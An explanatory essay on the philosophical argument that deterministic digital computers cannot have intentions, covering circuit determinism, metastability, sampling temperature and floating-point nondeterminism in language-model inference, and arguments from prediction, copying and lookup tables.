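# Can a deterministic digital computer have intentions?

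## What is the argument that a deterministic machine cannot have intentions?

An intention is a state of being committed to doing something, such as catching the noon train. One argument that a digital computer cannot have intentions, called the determinism argument here, is based on how its circuits work. They always give the same output when they hold the same stored contents and receive the same input. According to this argument, a thing that can only repeat itself in this way does not mean to do anything, however purposeful its output looks.

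Ordinary speech conflicts with the determinism argument, because people describe computers as trying to do things. Somebody asked the AskPhilosophers website whether a computer that is "trying" to execute some code, but is still waiting for a signal, intends to execute it. The philosopher Louise Antony (2012) replied that the questioner had presupposed the answer. Trying to do something involves intending to do it, so unless "trying" was a metaphor, the computer already had an intention. Anyone who accepts the determinism argument has to treat "trying" as a metaphor when it is applied to any computer.

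Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Digital circuits are deterministic.
2. Software does nothing that its circuits do not do.
3. Whatever has intentions must be able to respond differently in indistinguishable situations.
4. So no software has intentions.

This version is a reconstruction. Several writers have made similar arguments, but none appears to have published these exact steps. The phrase "consistent outputs for indistinguishable inputs", which summarizes premise 1, has no known author.

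### Intention, intentionality and free will

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) follows the philosopher Michael Bratman in distinguishing intending from wanting by commitment. On this view, someone who intends to do something stops constantly reconsidering every option and rules out choices that conflict with the plan. For example, a traveller who intends to catch the noon train no longer considers the one o'clock, and she turns down a lunch invitation that would make her miss her train.

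Intentionality is a technical term for the property of being about something, which is much broader than being an intention. The belief that the noon train is running late has intentionality because it is about a train, but it doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. Every intention has intentionality, but most states with intentionality are not intentions. The two are easy to confuse because "intentional" is the adjective for both. Either is also easy to group with free will. *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots* (Simon, 2020), for example, denies that robots have intentionality or free will, and treats both as requirements for moral agency. The determinism argument is only about intentions. A chess program might have states that are about the board without having any intention to win.

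Everyday cases also show that a person can intend an act without doing it freely. A heavy smoker who lights a cigarette after breakfast intends to light it, whether or not she could have held off. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) therefore discusses intentional agency separately within the larger question of free will. Determinism is a long-standing worry about free will. The determinism argument works only if determinism is a worry about intention too, which is what premise 3 claims.

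### What each premise claims

Premise 1 is about machines of a certain kind. A deterministic machine is one whose present state and input fix its next state and its output. If $s_t$ is what the machine has stored at tick $t$ of its clock and $i_t$ is the input at that tick, then

$$s_{t+1} = \delta(s_t, i_t), \qquad o_t = \lambda(s_t, i_t),$$

where $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are functions, so that each pair of state and input has exactly one successor and one output. *A Complete Theory of Sequential Digital Circuits* (2022) builds this into the definition: digital circuits, in the sense that matters there, are deterministic circuits with clear inputs and outputs that work on discrete signals.

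For a machine with memory, two situations are indistinguishable only if both the input and the stored state are the same. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* (2025) distinguishes circuits without memory, whose output depends only on the current input, from the more typical circuits that combine the input with a current state and then update the state. A vending machine that charges two coins for a drink is the second kind. The first coin produces nothing, and the second, identical coin produces a can. This is still deterministic, because counting the first coin changed the machine's state.

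Three other ideas tend to get mixed up with determinism.

- **Predictability.** A system is predictable if someone could work out in advance what it will do, and a deterministic system need not be predictable in practice. Federico Faggin, whom Robinson, in *Irreducible by Federico Faggin*, credits with inventing the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, used a tossed coin to make the point in an interview with Thought Economics. Nobody in the room can say how the coin will land, yet in classical physics a person with all the information could. He thinks that AI models with trillions of parameters seem unpredictable for the same reason: nobody can follow that many steps.
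- **Computability.** A process is computable if some step-by-step procedure yields it. Imagine a shop that opens or stays shut each day according to a sealed ledger, one page per day. The ledger fixes everything, so the shop's opening is deterministic. But suppose page $n$ records whether the $n$th program on a complete list of computer programs would ever finish running. Then no procedure could produce the ledger, as follows from work that Alan Turing published in 1936. Some objections to machine minds are really objections to computation, and they stand or fall separately from this one.
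- **Determinism about the world.** This is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future. A traffic light that goes from green to amber to red on a timer is a deterministic machine whether or not the thesis is true. If it is true, the pedestrians are deterministic as well, which will matter once brains come into the comparison.

According to premise 2, the program adds nothing to what the hardware does. *AI's dirty little elephant in the room*, a science forum post by mcompengr (2014), makes this point at the level of logic gates. Engineers can carry out any digital computation using only NAND gates, which output 0 when both inputs are 1 and output 1 otherwise. Memory and microcode have also removed any firm line between hardware and software. Because Boolean logic is deterministic, the poster doubted that such a machine could have free will. A forum post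 carries no authority, but this one fairly represents how the first two premises look to someone who thinks in terms of circuits. When a chess program castles, transistors switch, and there is no second event in which the software does something more. For the argument to work, the premise must cover what software *could* do as well as what it does, so the program must have no ability to vary its response that the circuits lack.

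Premise 3, the only premise that mentions intentions, requires more than a list of options. A chess program already has alternatives in a weak sense, since it lists the legal moves and picks the one with the best score. John McCarthy (2002) built a theory on that weak sense in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*. In his theory, a person has choices among actions and takes the one whose consequences seem most preferred, and the mechanism that does the choosing can be deterministic. Premise 3 requires that something with intentions could have chosen differently in exactly the same situation. The chess program does not meet this requirement, because it always picks the same move when given the same position and the same stored contents.

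The premise states only a necessary condition for intention, so a defender of the argument can agree that randomness is not enough. For example, a lump of radioactive material could emit a particle now or a second later without any difference in its situation, but nobody thinks it intends to emit the particle.

### Who has argued this way

Adrian Wyard argued in *Digital Computers will Always be Machines* that Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and comparable systems have no capacity for agency. He wrote that they are digital, hence "fully deterministic", so we can reliably trace whatever they do, after the fact, to an external source, which may be the programmer, a stimulus from the environment, or a combination.

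The tracing step is right for any machine that fits the two equations above. Substitute the equation for the first state into the equation for the second, and so on up to the present, and the output becomes a function of the starting state and the inputs so far:

$$o_t = F(s_0, i_0, i_1, \ldots, i_t).$$

The programmer supplied $s_0$ and the environment supplied the rest. To conclude that the machine lacks agency, one must also assume that an agent must originate something that came from neither. This assumption is close to premise 3, but Wyard asks where behaviour comes from, while premise 3 is about whether it could have varied. A deterministic machine fails both tests. A machine with a component that reads random electrical noise may pass the test in premise 3 and still fail Wyard's, because it can vary its response but the variation can be traced to the noise.

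He was also more careful about robots than his title suggests. He said robotic agency was far from simple. He pointed to researchers in "situated AI" who want a robot's intelligence to come from its body and surroundings, with computation as only one component. His categorical claim covers systems that are entirely digital or digital at their core.

Rainer Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, applies similar reasoning to current AI. He writes that agency implies an intention of one's own, an internal representation of the situation, a potentially different outcome, a moment of conscious decision, and ultimately responsibility. He argues that AI systems get their "intentions" from outside and behave deterministically. ChatGPT can answer the same question in different ways, but Rehak attributes this variation to its developers' decision to build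 in random parameters, not to independent agency.

The "potentially different outcome" on that list is more or less premise 3, and the reply about ChatGPT answers an obvious objection to premise 1. But determinism is only part of Rehak's case. He separately claims that the goals belong to the people who built the system, and that objection would remain even if he gave up the one from determinism. He also limits his conclusion about design decisions with the words "as long as there is no AGI". AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system with human-like breadth and, as he describes the idea, motivation and consciousness. That limit fits poorly with the numbered argument, because an AGI on digital chips would be as deterministic as Deep Blue. If determinism alone excluded intention, there would be no exception to make. Perhaps he would answer that no digital computer will be an AGI;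 he reports that many experts doubt one could be.

The clearest published wording of premise 1 is in the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). B2C2 ran automated trading software on a cryptocurrency exchange operated by Quoine. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed nearly all of that software, had given it a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, for when the exchange's order book held too few usable orders. In April 2017, an oversight at Quoine led to 13 trades at about 250 times the going rate. Quoine cancelled them and argued that the contracts were void or voidable for mistake. The judges therefore had to apply a doctrine about what people know to trades made by programs.

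The judges noted that B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, which they took to mean that it would "always produce precisely the same output given the same input". They restated this as the claim that the software does just what its programmer told it to do and cannot develop its own responses to varying conditions. But determinism and the inability to develop new responses are different properties, and Premise 1 asserts only determinism. A deterministic program can still learn. If it is started twice from the same state on the same data, it will arrive at the same responses both times, even though nobody wrote those responses. The court described B2C2's software as both deterministic and unable to learn, so the case gave the judges no reason to distinguish the two properties.

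Some related arguments start from similar premises but reach different conclusions. Faggin told Thought Economics that because one can trace every step by which a computer produced its output, it "remains absolutely deterministic" and has no genuine understanding. A person could accept this claim about understanding and still leave open whether computers can have intentions. *If consciousness is dynamically relevant, artificial intelligence isn't conscious* (2023) argues that because manufacturers verify that a processor behaves as its computational theory prescribes, consciousness has no room to affect what the processor does. The paper expressly denies that this shows deterministic systems cannot be conscious, and its framework also allows for probabilistic processing, so it does not support the determinism argument.

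### Why a critic has to reject a premise

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Suppose a program has an intention. By premise 3, it can give either of two responses in indistinguishable situations. By premise 2, its circuits must then be able to do the same. This contradicts premise 1, so no software has intentions.

The proof depends on "indistinguishable" keeping one meaning throughout. If it meant only that the present input is the same, the vending machine would already break premise 1, because it treats two identical coins differently. So the word has to cover the stored state too, and that makes premise 3 much more demanding. It now requires that a person could have answered differently even with every memory, mood and passing thought exactly the same. A friend who gives one answer on Monday and another on Tuesday doesn't show this, because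 the friend has since slept, eaten and remembered Monday's conversation, and a machine with memory can change its answer for the same sort of reason.

Critics of premise 1 doubt that real computing systems are deterministic. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), for example, argues that a system composed of agents never can be, because of finite sampling. Critics of premise 2 hold that a program has abilities at the level of its goals and options that do not appear in any description of its circuits. Critics of premise 3 include McCarthy and other compatibilists, who think that free will can exist in a deterministic world. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) avoids premise 3 by ascribing agency to AI systems to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals, without testing whether they are deterministic.

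## Are digital computers deterministic?

Premise 1 looks doubtful as a claim about physical objects. The voltage on a wire inside a processor is never exactly the same twice, because heat moves the electrons randomly, neighbouring wires interfere, and the supply voltage dips whenever another part of the chip draws more current. A computer can repeat its results only if its design keeps these small differences from reaching the output.

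### How a circuit gets clean bits from noisy voltages

Digital circuits still consist of analog parts, as *Foundations of Digital Circuits* points out. The values 0 and 1 are an abstraction that designers lay over those parts by agreeing on thresholds. Under TTL, for decades a common convention for 5-volt chips, a circuit that sends a 0 must hold its output at or below 0.4 volts, while a circuit that receives must treat anything up to 0.8 volts as a 0. A circuit that sends a 1 must reach at least 2.4 volts, and a receiver must accept anything from 2.0 volts upwards. Senders have to meet a stricter standard than receivers, and the difference between the two standards is the noise margin:

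$$0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4 \text{ volts for a 0}, \qquad 2.4 - 2.0 = 0.4 \text{ volts for a 1}.$$

If a sender transmits a 0 at 0.4 volts and interference adds 0.3 volts, the receiver gets 0.7 volts and still reads it as a 0.

A margin would not be enough if noise built up from one gate to the next, as hiss does when someone makes copies of copies of a cassette. Logic gates prevent this by restoring the signal. In an inverter, the gate that turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, the incoming voltage only controls a switch that connects the output to either the power supply or ground. Inputs of 0.1 volts and 0.7 volts therefore both produce a 1 of at least 2.4 volts.

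In an idealized gate, the output changes little when the input varies within either valid range, and changes sharply when the input moves between them. Suppose a small change $\varepsilon$ in the input changes the output by $g\varepsilon$, with $g$ less than 1 inside the valid ranges. After $n$ gates, the change has shrunk to $g^n\varepsilon$. If $g$ is 0.1, a disturbance of 0.1 volts shrinks to 0.0001 volts after three gates.

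But a signal has to cross the steep middle region when it switches, and some paths through a circuit take longer than others. Most circuits handle this with a clock. Their storage cells, called flip-flops, copy their inputs only when the clock ticks, and designers leave enough time between ticks for the slowest path to settle. *Foundations of Digital Circuits* explains that without a common clock, small differences in component speed can put a circuit into an unexpected state.

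In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) called machines that jump between a finite number of clearly separate states "discrete-state machines". He added that "strictly speaking there are no such machines", because everything really moves continuously. Treating a light switch as definitely on or definitely off is a convenient fiction, but he thought this fiction captured a real difference between computers and the universe at large. Moving one electron by a billionth of a centimetre might decide whether an avalanche kills a man a year later, whereas small errors in a discrete-state machine do not grow like that. Signal restoration prevents them from growing. For the same reason, premise 1 does not require the world to be deterministic. Even if electrons move partly by chance, a gate gives the same bit as long as the chance movements stay within its margin.

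### Why the same input can give different outputs

A circuit without memory needs only the formula $o = \lambda(i)$, while a circuit with memory needs both of the equations given earlier, in which $\delta$ fixes the next state and $\lambda$ fixes the output. Turing gives a simple example of a machine with memory. A wheel clicks round a third of a turn every second unless someone stops it with a lever, and a lamp lights when the wheel is in one of its three positions. The wheel's position is the state, the lever is the input and the lamp is the output.

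| | Wheel at $q_1$ | Wheel at $q_2$ | Wheel at $q_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next position, lever released ($i_0$) | $q_2$ | $q_3$ | $q_1$ |
| Next position, lever applied ($i_1$) | $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_3$ |
| Lamp | off | off | on |

The first two rows are $\delta$ and the last row is $\lambda$, which in this machine depends only on the state. If the wheel starts at $q_1$ and the lever stays released, the lamp is off for two seconds, on for one, then off again, so the output changes even though the input stays the same.

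To an onlooker who can see only the lever and the lamp, $q_1$ and $q_2$ look the same, because in both the lever is released and the lamp is off. One second later, the lamp comes on in the second case and stays off in the first. The wheel was in a different position each time, so the different outcomes don't show that the machine can respond differently in identical situations.

The wheel's position depends on its past in a simple way. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2, and let $n$ be the number of seconds for which the lever has been released. Then

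$$\text{position} = (\text{starting position} + n) \bmod 3.$$

If two wheels start in the same position and one clicks 2 times while the other clicks 2,000 times, they end in the same position and behave identically from then on. The past affects what a machine does next only through the state it has left the machine in, so "same input, same output" is true only if "input" includes that state.

The complete state of a real computer includes a lot of information. Turing estimated that the machine then running at Manchester had about $2^{165{,}000}$ possible states. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds more than 100 billion bits in that memory alone, and two such laptops are in the same state only if all those bits match. When a program behaves differently even though someone ran it the same way as before, the usual explanation is that some of those bits had changed.

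### Where real hardware departs from the ideal

The clock protects only signals synchronized with it. A signal from a key press, or from a chip with its own clock, can change just as a flip-flop copies it. The flip-flop may then read the voltage partway through the change and stay balanced between 0 and 1, like a pencil standing on its point. Engineers call this condition metastability.

Near the balance point, a small offset $v_0$ grows exponentially, as $v(t) = v_0 e^{t/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a time constant of the flip-flop. The time it takes to reach a clear value $V$ is therefore

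$$t = \tau \ln\frac{V}{v_0}.$$

The smaller the initial offset, the longer the wait, and no finite time is long enough for every offset. What engineers can do is make long waits very rare. If a design allows a time $t_r$ for the flip-flop to settle, the average time between failures is

$$\frac{e^{t_r/\tau}}{T_w f_c f_d},$$

where $T_w$ is the width of the vulnerable window around each tick, $f_c$ is the clock frequency and $f_d$ is the rate at which the outside signal changes. Take some illustrative values: 20 picoseconds for both $\tau$ and $T_w$, a 1-gigahertz clock and a signal that changes 100 million times a second. If the design allows half a nanosecond for settling, the circuit fails about every ten hours. If it allows a full nanosecond, the circuit fails about once in 82 million years.

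The computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that no design could eliminate the problem completely. His paper "Buridan's Principle", written in 1984 and published in 2012, takes its name from the ass that starves between two equal piles of hay. Suppose the ass's position after one minute varies continuously with where it started. If it starts close enough to either pile, it ends up at that pile. By continuity, some starting point in between must leave it at neither pile after a minute, and the same reasoning works for an hour. Lamport concluded that nothing can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying quantity. He applied this to people as well, such as a driver deciding whether to stop at a railway crossing.

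Metastability can make the state-machine equations fail even without physical randomness. In classical physics, the tiny offset $v_0$ and later noise determine whether the flip-flop settles to 0 or 1. But $v_0$ is not one of the machine's bits, so two runs can have the same stored and input bits and still reach different states.

Radiation can have the same effect. A particle from a cosmic-ray shower, or from traces of radioactive material in the chip's packaging, can leave enough charge in a memory cell to turn a 0 into a 1. In a 2003 election in Schaerbeek, Belgium, a voting computer gave one candidate 4,096 votes too many. That number is $2^{12}$, exactly the error that one flipped bit would cause. A spontaneous flip became the accepted explanation, though nobody could observe what caused it. Servers commonly use memory with extra check bits, which let the hardware find and correct any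 single flipped bit in a word.

Timing races are more common, and they don't require a fault. Suppose a shared counter stands at 5 and two processors each add 1 to it by reading the number, adding, and writing the result back. The counter ends at 7 if one processor finishes before the other starts, but at 6 if both read the 5 before either writes. The order can depend on how long a memory access takes or when a network packet arrives. A complete description of the hardware would include those timings, but the program's text and its data do not.

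Finally, engineers sometimes want unrepeatable behaviour. Intel has built processors with a random-number generator that repeatedly puts a small circuit into a metastable state, so that thermal noise determines whether it settles on 0 or 1. Turing had already described computers "with a random element", which could follow instructions such as throwing a die and storing the result. Some people described such machines as having free will, though Turing said he would not use the phrase himself. He also pointed out that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine whose choices depend on the digits of π would behave in a similar way.

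### What sampling temperature does

Chatbots are the most familiar apparent exception to premise 1, since they can give different answers to the same question. Rehak replied that their developers chose to build in random parameters, which is correct about one source of the variation. The randomness from that source is usually not physical.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token $i$ in its vocabulary, the model computes a score $z_i$, called a logit. A formula then converts the scores into probabilities:

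$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The number $T$ is the sampling temperature. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy customer-service system with four possible next tokens.

| Next token | Score | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
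| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The scores are the same in every column. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and a high temperature spreads it out. The formula would divide by zero at $T = 0$, so programs usually handle that setting by always choosing the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding.

At higher temperatures, the program picks a token by drawing a number between 0 and 1. It lays the probabilities end to end along that interval and takes the token whose stretch contains the number. At $T = 1$, a draw of 0.5 selects the order lookup and a draw of 0.7 selects escalation. The draw normally comes from a pseudo-random number generator, which is deterministic and produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same internal state. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that the output is fixed once the generator's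 state, the model, the text so far, the decoding method and the numerical environment are fixed. The generator is like Turing's wheel, but with vastly more positions. A user who gets two different answers to one question can't see the generator's state, just as the onlooker could see only the lever and the lamp and not the wheel.

An agent is a system in which a model acts by calling tools such as search engines. A single different token can lead the agent to run a different search and reach a different outcome. The search engine may also return different results for the same query. This changes the model's input, so fixing the random number generator's state doesn't prevent it.

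### Why answers vary even at temperature 0

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so at temperature 0 the same prompt ought to produce the same text. Often it does not. The reason is that computers round. They store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of significant digits, and the rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. With three significant digits, for instance,

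$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000, \qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010,$$

because 1004 rounds to 1000, while 1008 rounds to 1010. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, a short program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum was zero, but the program got 102 different results.

Differences in timing were a common explanation for why a computer would add the same numbers in a different order. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, have many cores working at once, and if each core adds its share to a running total when it finishes, the order will vary. The study found that this happens in some GPU programs but not in the calculation that produces a language model's next token, which normally avoids adding numbers this way. In the study's test, a GPU multiplied the same two matrices a thousand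 times, and all the results were identical to the last bit.

They traced the variation to other people's requests instead. To save time, a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the GPU routines divide up their sums in the fastest way for that batch size. With a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum alone. With a small one, some cores would sit idle, so the routine splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts afterwards. That changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which slightly changes the scores. The amount of traffic on the server can therefore affect the answer a user gets, though the content of other users' prompts does not.

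To measure the effect, the study sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and the other 8 gave it as "New York City".

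The remedy was to rewrite the routines so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. With these "batch-invariant" routines, all 1,000 answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the ordinary software, 55 seconds on the first deterministic version and 42 seconds on an improved one.

One change to the arithmetic removed all the variation, so this experiment is good evidence about the cause. It used only one prompt, though, so its count of 80 can't be treated as typical. Other measurements vary widely. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt whose answer changed at the 58th token in a batch of 8 but stayed the same in batches of 32 and 128. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), repeated runs changed the scores of up to 9.3% of items in a set of school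 mathematics problems, but changed no scores in a test of sorting bank customers' queries. Long answers were the most sensitive.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a reason for that sensitivity. They ran 350 requests one at a time and then again on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, because rounding can change the choice only when the leading candidates are nearly tied. But each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the first difference usually led to others almost immediately. A longer answer has more near-ties and therefore more chances to diverge.

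*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that greedy outputs can also differ with the type and number of GPUs. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026), three runs of one test with identical settings gave scores of 0.3584, 0.3553 and 0.3573. The serving software had set aside working memory according to how much was free at start-up, and this affected how it grouped the requests. None of these differences is random in the way that radioactive decay may be. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the cause of the batch effect as "not stochastic, but numerical".

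LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a deterministic mode based on this remedy for SGLang, a widely used serving program, in the same month as the original study. Deterministic inference can still be much slower. When Gond and colleagues added one request that needed a repeatable answer to ten that did not, the whole server slowed from a possible 931 tokens a second to about 415. They propose generating text the fast way, rechecking it in fixed-size blocks with a fixed order of addition, and returning to the last matching token if the results differ. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

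The first deterministic modes were incomplete. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in two serving programs, SGLang and vLLM, by comparing the models' raw scores bit by bit. They varied the batches, whether the server read a prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reused stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four configurations matched every time with one Llama model, but all four showed mismatches in every category with a Gemma model. These figures do not measure how often answers changed, because a mismatch in the scores need not change the chosen token.

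Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. They also supplied a machine-checked proof that, under stated assumptions, scheduling and stored work cannot alter a request's scores. The proof covers one GPU with fixed software and relies on the compiler being correct. It does not show that the answers are good, since a system that always returned zero would also be deterministic, as Qin and colleagues point out.

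### In what sense premise 1 is true

Whether the Feynman experiment refutes premise 1 depends on what counts as the machine. Thinking Machines Lab made this point about its own results. Given exactly the same set of requests from all its users, the server always does the same thing, but an individual user controls only one of those requests, and the rest look random to that user. Qin and colleagues call an individual request deterministic if the same model, set-up, prompt and sampler state always give the same scores, whatever else the server is doing. Meeting that definition takes special engineering. Premise 1 requires only that the machine as a whole be deterministic, a weaker property that ordinary servers mostly have already.

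So premise 1 is true in the sense that two runs of a digital machine will go through the same states and produce the same outputs if they start in the same state and receive the same input. This assumes that the machine is working without faults and has no component that draws bits from physical noise. Its state here means everything it has stored, including the positions of its pseudo-random generators. Its input means every signal that reaches it from outside, along with the exact timing of those signals and of its own clocks.

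Errors caused by metastability and radiation are exceptions to this, but engineers can make them so rare that it would be odd to base a theory of machine intention on them. Hardware random-number generators are a more serious exception, because they are designed to be unpredictable. Counting their noise as one more input would not save the premise, because anything would then be deterministic. Even a lump of radioactive material would always do the same thing "given the same input" if each decay counted as an input. The premise has content only if it excludes machines with these generators, and then the argument, as stated, does not apply to software that runs on them.

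Whether noise could help a machine intend anything is a separate question, but the exception is a problem for anyone who wants to conclude that no software has intentions. Imagine two copies of the same chatbot, one taking its random draws from a pseudo-random generator and the other from thermal noise. Premise 1 is true of the first copy and false of the second, yet, as Turing saw, someone talking to them normally couldn't tell which was which.

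## Can a deterministic machine be predicted, replayed, copied or replaced by a table?

If a machine's state and input determine what it does next, several things seem to follow. Someone who knows both could predict its behaviour. Someone who saves the state could restore it later and replay the same behaviour, or load it into a second machine to make a copy. And since the outputs depend only on the starting state and the inputs so far, a table listing them all could replace the machine. Some of these claims hold only with large qualifications, and even one that holds without any may have no bearing on intention, though such claims can make it look as if a machine acts without intending anything.

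### Prediction

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew the position and motion of everything in the universe and could calculate the whole future from them. In 1950 Turing compared this with predicting a discrete-state machine, which he thought was "rather nearer to practicability" because small errors do not grow in such a machine as they do in the wider world. For his three-position wheel, the formula given earlier gives the prediction in one step.

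Few programs allow such a shortcut. Consider a program that starts with a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. It takes 10 steps from 26 but 111 steps from 27, climbing as high as 9,232 on the way. Nobody knows a formula that gives the number of steps for every starting number, so predicting the machine means carrying out the same procedure elsewhere and finishing first.

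A machine is even harder to predict for someone who can see only its answers. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that replied to any sixteen-digit number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to use the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried.

Seth Lloyd, a physicist at MIT, argued in "A Turing Test for Free Will" (2012) that a decision-maker cannot in general foresee its own decisions, even if the process that produces them is completely deterministic. His reasoning resembles Turing's 1936 proof. Suppose a program could take a full description of any decision-maker and its situation, and correctly forecast within $T$ steps whether it will decide yes or no. Someone could then build a decision-maker that runs this program on its own description and does the opposite, which would make the forecast wrong. This decision-maker would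 need $T + c$ steps, where $c$ is the few extra steps for fetching the description and reversing the answer. So no forecasting program that takes $T$ steps can be right about every decision-maker that takes up to $T + c$ steps, and a general method of forecasting decisions cannot be reliably quicker than making them.

Lloyd's argument only rules out a quick method of prediction that works every time. An outsider with a faster computer can still predict the contrary decision-maker by running it to the end. Many decisions are also easy to foresee, such as the coffee order of someone who has ordered the same thing for ten years.

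Lloyd used it to explain why decision-makers feel free. In his test, a decision-maker answers four questions: whether it makes decisions, whether it reasons its way to them, whether it can model its own behaviour and that of others, and whether it can predict its decisions beforehand. One that can truthfully answer yes to all but the last will tend to believe that it has free will. Lloyd meant this to cover machines as well as people.

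Lloyd's argument does not help a machine satisfy premise 3, because a deterministic decision-maker would still repeat its choice in an indistinguishable situation, whether or not it could have foreseen that choice. The argument removes a different ground for suspicion, that the outcome was already known before the machine worked it out, since often nobody knew. Even where somebody did know, it is hard to see why that should matter. A waiter who starts making a regular customer's espresso when she walks in does not stop her from intending to order one. Intentions even make people easier to predict. Because the traveller intends to catch the noon train, her sister can count on finding her at the station.

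### Copying and rewinding

Programmers routinely restore programs to earlier states. Mozilla developed a tool called rr that records everything a program receives from outside, including the timing of interruptions, and can then replay the run exactly, any number of times. If a fault occurs in only one run in a thousand, a programmer who has recorded that run can reproduce the fault in every replay. An operator could similarly save an AI agent's state before a negotiation, try ten opening offers in simulation, and restore the saved state after each. The agent would then make the final offer with no memory of the simulations.

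The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested in "The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine" (2013) that being copyable might separate programs from people better than determinism does. He was writing about free will, and he presented the idea as a speculation that science could refute. A program's state is a string of bits, which anyone with access can read and copy. A person's state might be impossible to copy perfectly if her actions sometimes depend on microscopic quantum states in her brain, because quantum mechanics does not allow perfect copying of an unknown quantum state.

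The proof of that last claim is short. Quantum mechanics assigns to any two states an overlap $s$, whose size runs from 0 for states that a measurement can always tell apart to 1 for identical states. When each state comes with a perfect copy of itself, the overlap of the two pairs is $s \times s$. But the evolution of an isolated quantum system never changes overlaps, so a machine that copied both states would need

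$$s = s^2,$$

which is true only if $s$ is 0 or 1. No machine can copy two states that partly overlap.

Physicists can give exact probabilities for radioactive decay, and Aaronson did not think that choosing at random with known odds like these would amount to freedom. He was interested in Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. He proposed that some quantum states left over from the early universe might be uncertain in this way, and that brains might amplify them. If so, nobody could build a device that scanned a living person and reliably forecast her choices, or even the odds of each, so building one would refute the proposal.

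One objection to Aaronson's view is that the weather also amplifies microscopic events, yet nobody thinks a thunderstorm has free will. He replied that this sort of unpredictability was at most a necessary condition for free will, and that a thunderstorm lacks the intelligence that would make the question interesting. Another objection imagines an AI that consults a gerbil in a box whenever it needs a random choice. If the gerbil's brain contains the right quantum states, nobody can copy the AI and gerbil together. Aaronson answered that one could replace the gerbil with an ordinary source of random numbers and the AI would work much as before, whereas a brain might have no clear boundary between a part that could be replaced this way and the rest.

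The gerbil seems to be a bigger problem for extending the idea to intention. It is hard to believe that connecting a gerbil would give intentions to an AI that had none, and unplugging it would not obviously take them away from an AI that had some. Being uncopyable is also not unique to living things, since a quantum computer can hold states that nobody can copy.

Copying a person, if it were possible, would not remove her intentions either. If someone duplicated the traveller overnight, two people would wake up intending to catch the noon train. It would be hard to say which of them owned the ticket and which was bound by the original traveller's promises. Those questions are about identity and responsibility, and they arise only because both women have plans. Copying and rewinding programs raises similar questions, which matter if someone wants to hold a program to an agreement, but they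 give no reason to deny that each running copy intends something.

### Replacing the machine with a table

A deterministic machine with a limited set of possible inputs can have only finitely many input histories over a limited period. A table could therefore list every history with the output that follows it, and a device that looked up the entries would behave exactly like the machine over that period.

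The table would be very large. Suppose a user can type exactly 20 characters, each of them one of 26 letters or a space. The number of possible inputs is

$$27^{20} \approx 4 \times 10^{28}.$$

At one atom per entry, the table would need about as many atoms as six human bodies contain. A device that checked a billion entries a second would take more than a trillion years to go through it once. The table also covers only one question. A machine with memory may answer the third question differently depending on the first two, so a table for three questions in a row needs $27^{60}$ entries for the last answer alone. That is about $8 \times 10^{85}$ entries, more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe.

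For this reason, Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his work on causal reasoning, dismissed a table as a way to cheat in a test of understanding, as the computer scientist Mark Bishop (2020) reports in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning wont fix it*. This means the table is not a practical threat, but it doesn't settle what to say about such a table if one existed.

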